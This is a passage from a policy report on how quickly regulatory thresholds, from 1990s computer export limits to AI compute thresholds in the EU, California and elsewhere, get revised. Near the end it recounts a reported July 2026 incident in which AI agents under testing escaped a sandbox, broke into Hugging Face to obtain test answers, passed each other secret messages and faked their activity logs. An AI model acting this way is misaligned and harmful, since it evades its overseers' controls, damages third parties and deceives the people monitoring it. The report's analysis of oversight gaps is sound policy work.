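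Ordinary desktop computers passed the old 2,000 MTOPS level during the wait. In testimony to Congress that October, Hoydysh (1999), a Unisys executive speaking for a coalition of computer makers, put Apple's new Power Mac G4 at 2,775 MTOPS and a model in IBM's Aptiva line at 2,130. A business server with two common Intel processors reached about 2,400.

The 1997 act allowed these sales but required ten days' notice and a later government check for every machine, which was hardly workable for a product that shops sold by the thousand. The Information Technology Industry Council (2000) told Senator Harry Reid that Apple and IBM could effectively no longer sell some personal computers in certain markets. The council was lobbying for a shorter wait, so it had reason to stress the damage, but ordinary computers were clearly getting faster. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls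 on Supercomputers* put Pentium III desktops of the time at about 1,300 MTOPS and predicted that Intel would release chips above 5,000 the next year.

The cost of a waiting period depends on how fast the technology improves. If a quantity grows by a factor of g each year, then over a wait of d days it grows by:

g^(d/365)

At 2.4-fold a year, the rate at which the export limits rose, a 180-day wait allows growth of about 50%. The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, so it would more than double in that time. During a 60-day wait, it would grow by about 30%.

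In May 2000 the House of Representatives voted 415 to 8 to cut the wait from 180 days to 60, and the change became law that October. The shorter wait applied only to later reports. Clinton had reported a new level of 28,000 MTOPS on 30 August, so exporters had to wait until 26 February 2001 for the advance-notice requirement to rise to that level, according to the rule in the Federal Register (2000). By then the White House had announced a licensing limit of 85,000 MTOPS.

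The Arms Control Association reports that officials considered tying the limits to the market automatically, but the Defense Department refused. The administration instead promised in July 1999 to review the limits every six months, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001). The next three revisions came four to seven months apart, so the promised timetable produced regular changes, which the power to revise the limits had not done on its own.

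### The evidence behind the revisions

The frequent revisions often rested on poor evidence. To justify raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, the president's report predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002, and named ten companies that would make them. When GAO contacted the ten, only Unisys was making them. Officials had relied on what the industry told them, and the Commerce Department said it lacked the resources for a formal study of foreign supply. The revision had begun with a letter from the coalition that Hoydysh had represented in 1999.

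The report also included little about military uses, although the law required it to cover all of them. GAO found that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs. Defense officials said they had based the figure on the market and on what they believed they could control. Yet the Energy Department had concluded in a 2001 report that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help Chinese weapons designers.

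AI thresholds involve the same conflict of aims. Faster commercial computers don't raise the amount of computing power that helps a weapons designer, so a limit that rises with the market will eventually exceed that amount. The Bush administration accepted this because it thought a lower limit could not be enforced.

GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) found that people had linked uncontrolled machines into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the licensing limit was 28,000. Scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, cautioned that such clusters were harder to operate than to build. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 concluded that a cluster could not match a single high-performance computer. The State Department still said in 2002 that clusters had made the controls ineffective, so the government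 had not settled whether its limit was useful.

Congress had imposed the wait, which burdened exporters, so that it could examine each change. But GAO found that the president's reports in both 2000 and 2001 left out much of the required analysis of military uses and national security.

### Fourteen years with the same unit

Officials changed the number often, but they kept the unit, MTOPS, until 2006. A study for the Commerce and Defense Departments had called MTOPS a poor benchmark in November 1995, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. Government and industry experts told GAO in 2000 that it was outdated and invalid. It was hard to replace partly because Congress had written it into the 1997 act. Commerce Secretary Donald Evans wrote in 2002 that replacing it would require changing the statute.

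The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS included operations on short numbers, which cheap chips had come to perform in bulk for sound and video. Counting these operations could overstate a machine's scientific ability by a factor of two. MTOPS also failed to distinguish clusters of ordinary processors from vector computers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to many numbers at once and matter more for military work.

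The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only calculations on long numbers and gives vector processors three times the weight of others:

adjusted peak performance = weight × peak speed in trillions of operations per second

The new limit was a score of 0.75, calculated by multiplying a computer's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by a weight of 0.9 for vector processors or 0.3 for any others. An ordinary machine with a peak speed of 2 trillion operations per second scored 0.6 and needed no export licence, while a vector machine half as fast scored 0.9 and needed one. The bureau expected licence applications to fall by about 90%, which meant only six fewer in six months, so the old limit was affecting very few exports by then.

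In the end, the administration changed the unit without an amendment to the act. It agreed on the new formula with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, and then reported the new level to Congress under the existing procedure.

While rewriting the rules, the bureau also found an outdated threshold in a provision that exempted computers of 500 MTOPS or less from a duty to notify Congress about certain exports. Officials had "repeatedly overlooked" it when they raised the main limit, and by 2006 no computer slow enough to qualify for the exemption was still subject to export controls. AI rules could end up with similarly outdated thresholds if legislators copy a number into several provisions and later update only one.

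Setting limits by international agreement has continued to cause delays. Wassenaar members agreed to a limit of 190,000 MTOPS in December 2002, and the United States adopted it as its general control level a year later (Bureau of Industry and Security, *High Performance Computer Update*, 2003). The members agreed to a further increase in December 2009, but the president did not report it to Congress until February 2011 (Visual Compliance, *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*). The United States published its rule implementing the 2011 agreements about seven months after the members reached them (Federal Register, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2012), and its rule for the 2015 agreements after about nine months (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2016). The Bureau of Industry and Security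 (2023) was still adjusting the limit in February 2023, 14 months after the members had agreed on the change.

### Chips designed to fit the rule

The same bureau restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Its rule covered a chip only if it met two conditions. The chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to reach a computing score of at least 4,800:

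computing score = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing score but was not covered by the rule because it exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 Nvidia introduced the H800, which scored about 15,800, more than three times the computing limit, but also stayed below the limit on data transfer. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1.

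In October 2023 the bureau dropped the condition on data transfer, so a score of 4,800 alone triggered the controls. It also added a measure called performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips that each stayed below the limit. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said she expected to update the rules at least once a year.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which a chip of its density needed a licence. The H20 was slow at the arithmetic that the score measured, but it had very fast memory, which helps a finished model answer questions. A measure suited to training had again missed the computation used to produce answers. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence after all, and a few months later agreed to let sales resume.

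Officials could respond within a year because they had the power to rewrite the rule and could see the problem in published product specifications. AI developers rarely publish their training compute, so a regulator might not notice that a company had kept a model just below a threshold.

The A800 also shows a weakness of any rule that applies only when a product meets two conditions. A company can escape the rule by failing whichever condition is easier to avoid. The heavier duties in SB 53 also depend on two conditions. Few companies would cut their revenue below $500 million to avoid paperwork, but keeping a training run just below 10^26 operations would be much easier, especially for a developer with efficient methods.

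### The 180-day rule for email

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires American police to get a warrant before they read a stored email up to 180 days old. For older emails, the Act's text lets them use a subpoena, which often needs no judge's approval. Police who use a subpoena must notify the customer, but they can often delay the notice.

This distinction made some sense in 1986. Storage was expensive and people usually downloaded their email, so a message left on a provider's computer for six months looked abandoned. A House committee compared such messages to business records held by a third party. In 2004 Google launched Gmail with a gigabyte of free storage, and people began to keep years of private email on a company's servers.

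The email rule failed because it assumed that an email's age indicated whether its owner cared about it, and that had stopped being true. This fits Bennett Moses's account of how technology unsettles law. The number of days had not itself become outdated, as the MTOPS limits did, so changing it to 90 or 360 would not have helped.

In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of email, whatever its age. The Justice Department told Congress in 2013 that there was no principled basis for treating email differently once it is more than 180 days old. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant for all stored email, but the Senate never passed the bill, and the 180-day line is still in the statute.

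After *Warshak*, large email providers began to insist on warrants, so the decision repaired much of the damage. AI reporting laws have no such safeguard. Courts can strike down unconstitutional searches, but they can't order a developer to report a model that falls below the statutory threshold.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, ordered about a hundred named companies to report crashes that involved automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. It acted under an existing power to demand information from manufacturers, so it did not need a new statute or a formal rulemaking.

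A company must report certain crashes if the driving system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so the duty still applies when the software hands control back to the driver just before a collision. Because the trigger is an event, the test does not depend on how the software works or how capable it is, and a better driving system does not make it less accurate.

NHTSA amended the order in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. The 2025 version gave companies five days to report a serious crash instead of one. It also dropped some reports on driver-assistance crashes where the only consequence was a towed vehicle. But the basic duty to report crashes remained after a change of president.

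The reports gave NHTSA evidence it had lacked. In about the first ten months, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving automated driving systems. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392, partly because it had many such cars on the road and partly because they send crash data to the company automatically. A manufacturer whose cars don't do this may never learn of a crash. NHTSA therefore warned against using the totals to compare companies. An AI regulator would have similar trouble comparing developers if some monitored their own models more closely than others.

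A reporting duty that adapts well still needs enforcement. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless Cruise car struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. NHTSA could establish the omission because the crash was recorded on video.

### Drugs that resemble listed drugs

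American drug law bans substances by name, so chemists could alter a banned molecule slightly and sell the result until the government listed that too. The Controlled Substances Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 added a general standard. A substance intended for human consumption can count as a banned drug if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in the two strictest categories and it has, or the seller claims it has, a similar effect.

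The standard covers molecules that nobody had made in 1986, and Congress has not had to revise it for each new one. But the law doesn't define how similar a molecule must be to a banned drug. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal court in Colorado considered alphaethyltryptamine, a stimulant that was not on the list. Chemists disagreed about whether its structure was substantially similar to that of a banned drug, and the judge found the law unconstitutionally vague as applied to it. The government added the drug to the list the following year.

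Most courts have upheld the standard against such challenges. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that a defendant knew the substance was illegal or knew the features that made it an analogue. This requirement protects people who could not have known they were breaking the law, but it also makes cases harder to prove.

As a compromise, the Drug Enforcement Administration in 2018 temporarily banned all substances that differ from fentanyl, a powerful opioid, in one or more of five specified ways, and Congress made the ban permanent in 2025. A chemist can check a new molecule against the five changes without guessing what a jury will consider similar. But the definition also covers thousands of substances that nobody has tested, some of which may be harmless or medically useful.

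An AI law could adopt a similar standard, for example by requiring developers to report any model substantially similar in capability to one already covered. The early version of SB 1047 came close to this. Vagueness would do less harm in a reporting law than in one that can send people to prison, particularly if penalties applied only to developers who knew the relevant facts. But developers and officials would still have to agree on how to measure similarity.

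### Revision times compared

| Rule | Who could change it | Time between changes |
|---|---|---|
| Computer exports: the number | The president, after a report to Congress and a wait | Four months to three and a half years |
| Computer exports: the unit | The president, after international agreement; officials had thought it needed Congress | About 14 years |
| AI chip exports | The Bureau of Industry and Security | One year |
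| Stored email | Congress | No change in 40 years |
| Vehicle crash reports | NHTSA | Five weeks, 20 months and two years |
| Similar drugs | Congress, with courts interpreting the standard in each case | No change to the standard since 1986 |

The executive branch had the power to change every trigger that changed within a few years. The email rule, which only Congress could change, stayed the same despite a unanimous House vote to change it. This supports letting agencies revise the limits, but the drug standard shows that a rule can also last without amendments if its wording is general enough and someone is available to interpret it.

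The power to revise limits was not enough to keep them current either. The president could have raised the computer limits at any time between 1996 and 1999, but the administration put off the 1999 revision for months to avoid partisan attacks and acted after a long lobbying campaign by computer makers. Every later change to the Tier 3 limits was also an increase, as one would expect when the companies that a limit burdens are the main source of pressure and information.

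Officials instead tightened the chip rule because they could see that it was missing powerful products. An agency in charge of an AI threshold could do the same only if it had information about models below the threshold.

The three state AI laws specify both the number and the unit of measurement, so a bill that let an agency change only the number would risk repeating the history of MTOPS.

NHTSA's order avoided much of this trouble because it requires a report when a crash occurs. The closest AI equivalent is a duty to report incidents, which a legislature could define without referring to training compute.

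### Limits of the comparison

Five American rules are too few to show how often numerical limits fail, and well-known examples may be unusually bad or successful. These rules also differ from AI reporting laws in ways that affect what we can learn from them.

Export controls can block a company's sales, and Nvidia redesigned its chips because it stood to lose billions of dollars in China. A reporting duty mainly takes staff time, so companies may do less to evade compute thresholds for reporting than they did to evade the chip rule.

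Slow correction also hurt computer makers more than it would hurt AI developers. According to Hoydysh, a six-month wait in 1999 was about twice as long as the computer industry's typical product cycle. By contrast, an AI developer that files an unnecessary report can still release its model.

Crashes are easier to recognise than many AI incidents. They happen on public roads, often in front of witnesses, and leave damage that police and insurers record. If a model evades its developer's controls during internal use, the developer may be the only one who knows, and it may not be sure what happened. NHTSA's success with an event-based trigger is therefore weaker evidence that one would work for AI than the similarity of the two reporting duties suggests.

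The computer limits are a closer match, but officials could work out a machine's speed from its published design. They also mostly had to decide how far to raise the limit, whereas an AI agency would first have to decide whether to raise or lower its threshold.

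## How quickly AI's own reporting rules have been revised

Governments chose their first compute thresholds for AI in late 2023, and none has changed its number since. Several planned for changes from the start. The European Commission has the power to amend its threshold, and two California bills would have given a state body a similar power.

| Rule | Who can change the trigger | Record so far |
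|---|---|---|
| US reporting rule under Executive Order 14110 | Commerce Department | Proposal after ten months; president revoked the order four months later |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | No change in the 28 months since the Act entered into force |
| California SB 53 | Legislature, after yearly recommendations | First recommendations due 15 months after the governor signed the law |
| New York RAISE Act | Legislature | New trigger about three months after the governor signed the law |
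| China's generative AI rules | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Final rules three months after the first draft |
| US export-control order to Anthropic | Commerce Department | Models withdrawn the same day and restored after 19 days |

### An unfinished American rule

Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports from AI developers, and the department ran a pilot survey in early 2024. Its Bureau of Industry and Security did not propose a permanent rule until 11 September 2024, more than ten months after the order, when it published *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

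Companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months. The requirement would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), it would also have covered computing clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second and passed data between machines at 300 gigabits per second or more. A cluster of that size needs roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and, at 40% of peak speed, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The bureau would therefore have known which companies could carry out a covered run, even if they had not yet planned one.

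The bureau's proposal included one technical update, tripling the network speed of 100 gigabits per second that the executive order had set less than a year earlier. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rule would "help us keep pace with new developments in AI technology", according to Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*.

The public had until 11 October to comment. Trump won the presidential election less than four weeks later and revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The bureau never issued a final rule, and FR Tracker, a website that follows federal rulemaking, still lists the document as a proposal.

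Technical change did not cause the revocation. Grok 3, the first model known to pass the threshold, came out a month later. Because the rule covered plans for the next six months, xAI would have had to report that training run in advance. The Republican Party had promised to repeal the order in its July 2024 platform, two months before the bureau published its proposal, so the details of the rule can hardly have been the reason for the revocation.

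The new administration could have kept the reports without the order. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* notes that the proposal also relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry. That act was still in force in January 2025.

Slow rulemaking made the rule easier to abandon. If the bureau had issued a final rule in early 2024, the next administration would probably have needed a second rulemaking, or a vote in Congress, to repeal it. When an agency takes more than a year to write a rule, a new administration may drop it before it is final, and new technology may make it outdated.

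### Europe's unused power

The European Commission has had a stronger power to revise its rules, and has had it for longer. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, reproduced in EU AI Act's *Article 51*, it "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds for models with systemic risk. In a delegated act, the Commission changes details of an EU law under a power that the law gives it. The Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold, and can also add benchmarks and other indicators when technology changes. American officials lacked a similarly clear power over the MTOPS unit.

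Article 97 of the Act sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission consults experts from the member states. It normally also publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment.
2. It adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments.
3. Either body can block the act within three months, and can extend that period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority.
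4. If neither objects, the change takes effect without a vote in favour.

A draft could therefore become law in about four months. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they grow by about 70% in that time (5^(4/12) ≈ 1.7). That delay is tolerable for a threshold meant to last a year or two. The Commission could have completed the procedure several times since August 2024.

As early as July 2025, the independent experts who had led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice called for changes in a statement, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. They had written the chapter on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, and warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, give developers a quick way to contest their classification,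 and explore triggers that did not depend on compute.

France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that month in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked the Commission to speed up a delegated act that would raise the threshold to 10^26.

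The Commission's priorities for 2026 include a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But the Commission gave a lower priority to the criteria for designating individual models as systemic risks, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). Those criteria would matter more if the Commission raised the threshold and left more models to individual designation.

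The threshold remains 10^25. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update by 9 April 2026, although experts and EU governments had urged one. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

Staffing may explain some of the delay. The code's drafters praised the Commission's AI Office but said its staff constantly faced urgent deadlines, so "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They wanted a foresight unit and at least 100 people in the AI safety unit. A year later, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

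The Act also sets no date for reviewing the threshold. As adopted in 2024, it required the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses, but let the Commission decide when to change the threshold. The United States began revising its computer export rules regularly only after the administration promised to review the limits every six months.

European legislators have moved faster when they faced a deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments to the AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) marks up against the original text. Parliament and the Council adopted the final version less than eight months later, on 8 July 2026 (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The package postponed many of the obligations for high-risk systems that were due to begin that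 August. The Act will now take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission had preferred to keep the threshold separate from this simplification effort, so the threshold change fell behind the amendments even though it needed no new legislation.

### What the European delay has cost

Setting a threshold too low has had more serious consequences since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 million, the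 maximum would be 30% of turnover, so an overbroad threshold exposes small developers to proportionally larger penalties.

But a quick revision might have made the rule less accurate. In 2025 almost everyone who asked for a new threshold wanted a higher one, and 10^26 was the obvious candidate. Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models used less compute than that. If the Commission had granted the request, some of the most capable models would have fallen outside the presumption, and officials would have had to designate each one individually under criteria they had postponed. This doesn't seem to be why the Commission waited, but the delay kept a threshold that now looks more useful than the proposed replacement.

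The Commission now has better access to technical advice. It has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel whose tasks include advising on how to classify models, according to the European Commission. The panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that a week earlier, the AI Office presented a separate advisory forum with a review of recent technical developments that covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

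### How California lost its update clause

California legislators twice included in a bill the power to update the trigger for its requirements, but neither provision became law. The first, in SB 1047, covered compute thresholds. The proposed amendments in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) would have given this power to a new Frontier Model Division, supervised by a five-member board with seats for the AI industry, academia and the open-source community.

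When Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, he wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". The next bill, SB 53, at first included a way to do this. The July 2025 text, analysed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), would have let the state attorney general issue regulations redefining a "large developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The original threshold of 10^26 operations would have applied until the first regulation.

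In using this power, the attorney general had to consider expert and industry views, and whether developers could tell in advance that the law would apply to them. The new definition could cover only well-resourced developers at the frontier. If a smaller company created a substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general would have had to send the legislature a proposal and wait for a new law. Within these limits, the attorney general could still have lowered the threshold to 10^25 for companies like Anthropic and Google.

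Legislators removed this power and several other provisions in amendments dated 5 September 2025. The table compares the final version with the July bill, including the changes the committee proposed that month.

| Provision | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates to the trigger | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
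| Theft of model weights | An incident in every case | An incident only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control of a model | An incident if it causes death, injury or financial loss | An incident only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception by a model that subverts its developer's controls | An incident unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
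| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |

In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the bill's supporters narrowed it to address opponents' concerns. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations had said they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it, and two other business groups opposed it outright. Anthropic supported it. At least one change broadened the law by lowering the threshold in its definition of catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

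The committee considered the new text on 11 September, less than a week after the amendments, and noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The amendments therefore removed the attorney general's power with little public discussion. Companies could reasonably object that the power made planning harder, but legislators could have addressed much of that objection by adopting the limits on updates that LawAI's staff had suggested five months earlier.

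The California Agency Reports page *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a deadline for the Department of Technology's recommendations every 1 January from 2027, and in August 2026 it showed no report as filed. The California Department of Technology said it would review only public comments received before 1 June 2026. That cutoff was several weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face and six months before Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute. The department can still consider both because it must assess recent evidence, but commenters had no chance to discuss them.

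Even if the department recommended a new threshold on 1 January 2027 and the legislature passed it that year, the change would normally take effect in January 2028, more than four years after the White House chose 10^26. At the central estimate of efficiency gains, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen about a hundredfold by then. The attorney general could have changed the definition a year earlier under the July text.

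A workable system needs both a deadline and an agency that can act, and California and the European Union each have only one of these. California has a yearly deadline, but no agency there can act on it. The European Commission can act at any time but has no deadline. California's department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. If Congress also adopted 10^26, the department might find it harder to recommend a different threshold.

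### Revisions towards uniformity

New York shows that a legislature can revise an AI law quickly when its leaders and the governor agree. Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amendment followed in March 2026, before the law took effect. The amendment was meant to make the law consistent with California's, not to respond to new evidence about AI.

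Having the same rules in every state lowers companies' costs, but it also discourages each state from correcting the shared threshold, because a state that acted alone would make the rules differ again.

The draft Great American AI Act would override state laws for three years, preventing states from making such corrections. Any correction would have to come from Congress or an agency it had authorised to make one. Over those three years, the compute needed for a given ability would fall 27-fold (3^3) at the central estimate. Nobody has formally introduced the draft, according to Newsweek, so for now it is only a possible obstacle.

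### China's 2023 rules

China regulated generative AI much faster. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on 11 April 2023. It took public comments for a month. In July, it and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August, about four months after the draft.

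China's rules apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public on the mainland. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also undergo a security assessment and file information about its algorithm with the authorities. These requirements don't depend on training compute, so a more efficient training method cannot take a public chatbot outside the rules.

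Agencies could move quickly partly because they built on earlier rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media and did not need a new statute. They also made substantive changes between the draft and the final version. The draft required providers to guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final rules instead require effective measures to improve its quality, and they exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

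That exemption would be a serious gap in an American frontier law, because the three state laws partly concern what models do inside the companies that develop them. A service trigger also covers many ordinary products. The Cyberspace Administration reported that 302 generative AI services had completed registration by the end of 2024, far more than the number of models then known to have passed even the European threshold. This breadth suits the Chinese government, because a main purpose of its rules is to control what chatbots tell the public.

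The published text gave companies some certainty about whether they needed to register, but less about when they could launch. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after receiving approval. A reporting duty without an approval stage would avoid most of the uncertainty about launch dates.

### The export-control order of June 2026

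The US government intervened fastest, after a year and a half without a reporting rule. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on voluntary model reviews that allowed the government up to 30 days for each review. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which summarises an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's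 Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the arrangement that followed as a de facto licensing system. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

The episode shows how quickly an executive can act without a statute or a rulemaking. None of the reporting laws would have let officials respond to a specific concern within days. The government also reversed its decision within three weeks. If the models had posed an urgent danger, a recommendation to the legislature the following January would have come too late.

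But developers could not have predicted the order. The government did not publish it, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) relies on Anthropic's description of its contents. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the decision to an apparent report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, and criticises the government for acting without formal tests or an agreed threshold for danger. A company planning a training run can calculate whether it will pass 10^26 operations, but Anthropic had no similar way to work out that the government would object to a model it had already released. Its customers lost access without warning.

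The legal basis was also uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export law unprecedented, because the department applied technology-transfer rules to people who were only using a model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the Biden administration had created an export category for model weights, which could have been another route. Trump's Commerce Department rescinded the rule behind that category in May 2025, 13 months before it issued the order to Anthropic.

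### Speed and secrecy

The government completed its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The framework reportedly covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", as quoted by the Center. This relative capability trigger is much like the European definition. But without the full text, a developer outside the framework cannot tell how officials compare models or which date they use for "today".

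Participation is formally voluntary, but the June order gave companies a strong reason to cooperate. An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not legally have required permits without a statute, and that courts would have quickly blocked an attempt. A company that joins a voluntary system to avoid an export order may never bring the lawsuit that would test that argument.

The secrecy also defeats part of the purpose of a reporting requirement. Officials may learn a lot from testing models under the framework, but legislators, researchers and the public are not told which models officials tested or what they found. Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, sued in September to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

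Governments can act quickly without this degree of secrecy. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the technical limits in its 2022 chip rule and took comments afterwards. Publication helped Nvidia design around the limits, but the bureau still corrected them a year later. China's regulator published a draft, accepted comments and still finished within three months.

A legislature could also separate urgent orders from changes to the reporting threshold. California's AB 1 would let the Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release in an emergency, Newsweek reports. Officials with such a power would have less need to change the threshold suddenly, and could revise it on a published schedule.

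## What the reporting laws missed in July 2026

When AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's systems in July 2026, only one of the three state reporting laws, California's, was in force. The legislature had written it partly for events like this. According to the bill's opening findings, in ETO AGORA's copy, authorities need timely incident reports to learn of emerging risks to public safety. Yet a state official concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the intrusion.

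### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. To measure their full ability, researchers had turned off the filters that normally block such behaviour. They ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment without open internet access. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model got out of the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that nobody had told them to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

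Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. On 16 July it disclosed that an autonomous attacker had carried out more than 17,000 actions within hours. OpenAI then connected the attack to its own test and named its models on 21 July. On 20 July, it had disclosed that a different unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes soon after.

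Outside investigators from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published a fuller account in late August. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible when ordinary criminals break into an AI company, but here the company's own models carried out the attack, and SB 53 lists loss of control over a model among the incidents it covers.

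### The four categories

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, published within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena (2026) of LawAI compared the intrusion with the legal definition of a critical safety incident. They concluded that the state laws arguably did not require a report. New York and Illinois define the term exactly as California does, so their laws would have had the same gap.

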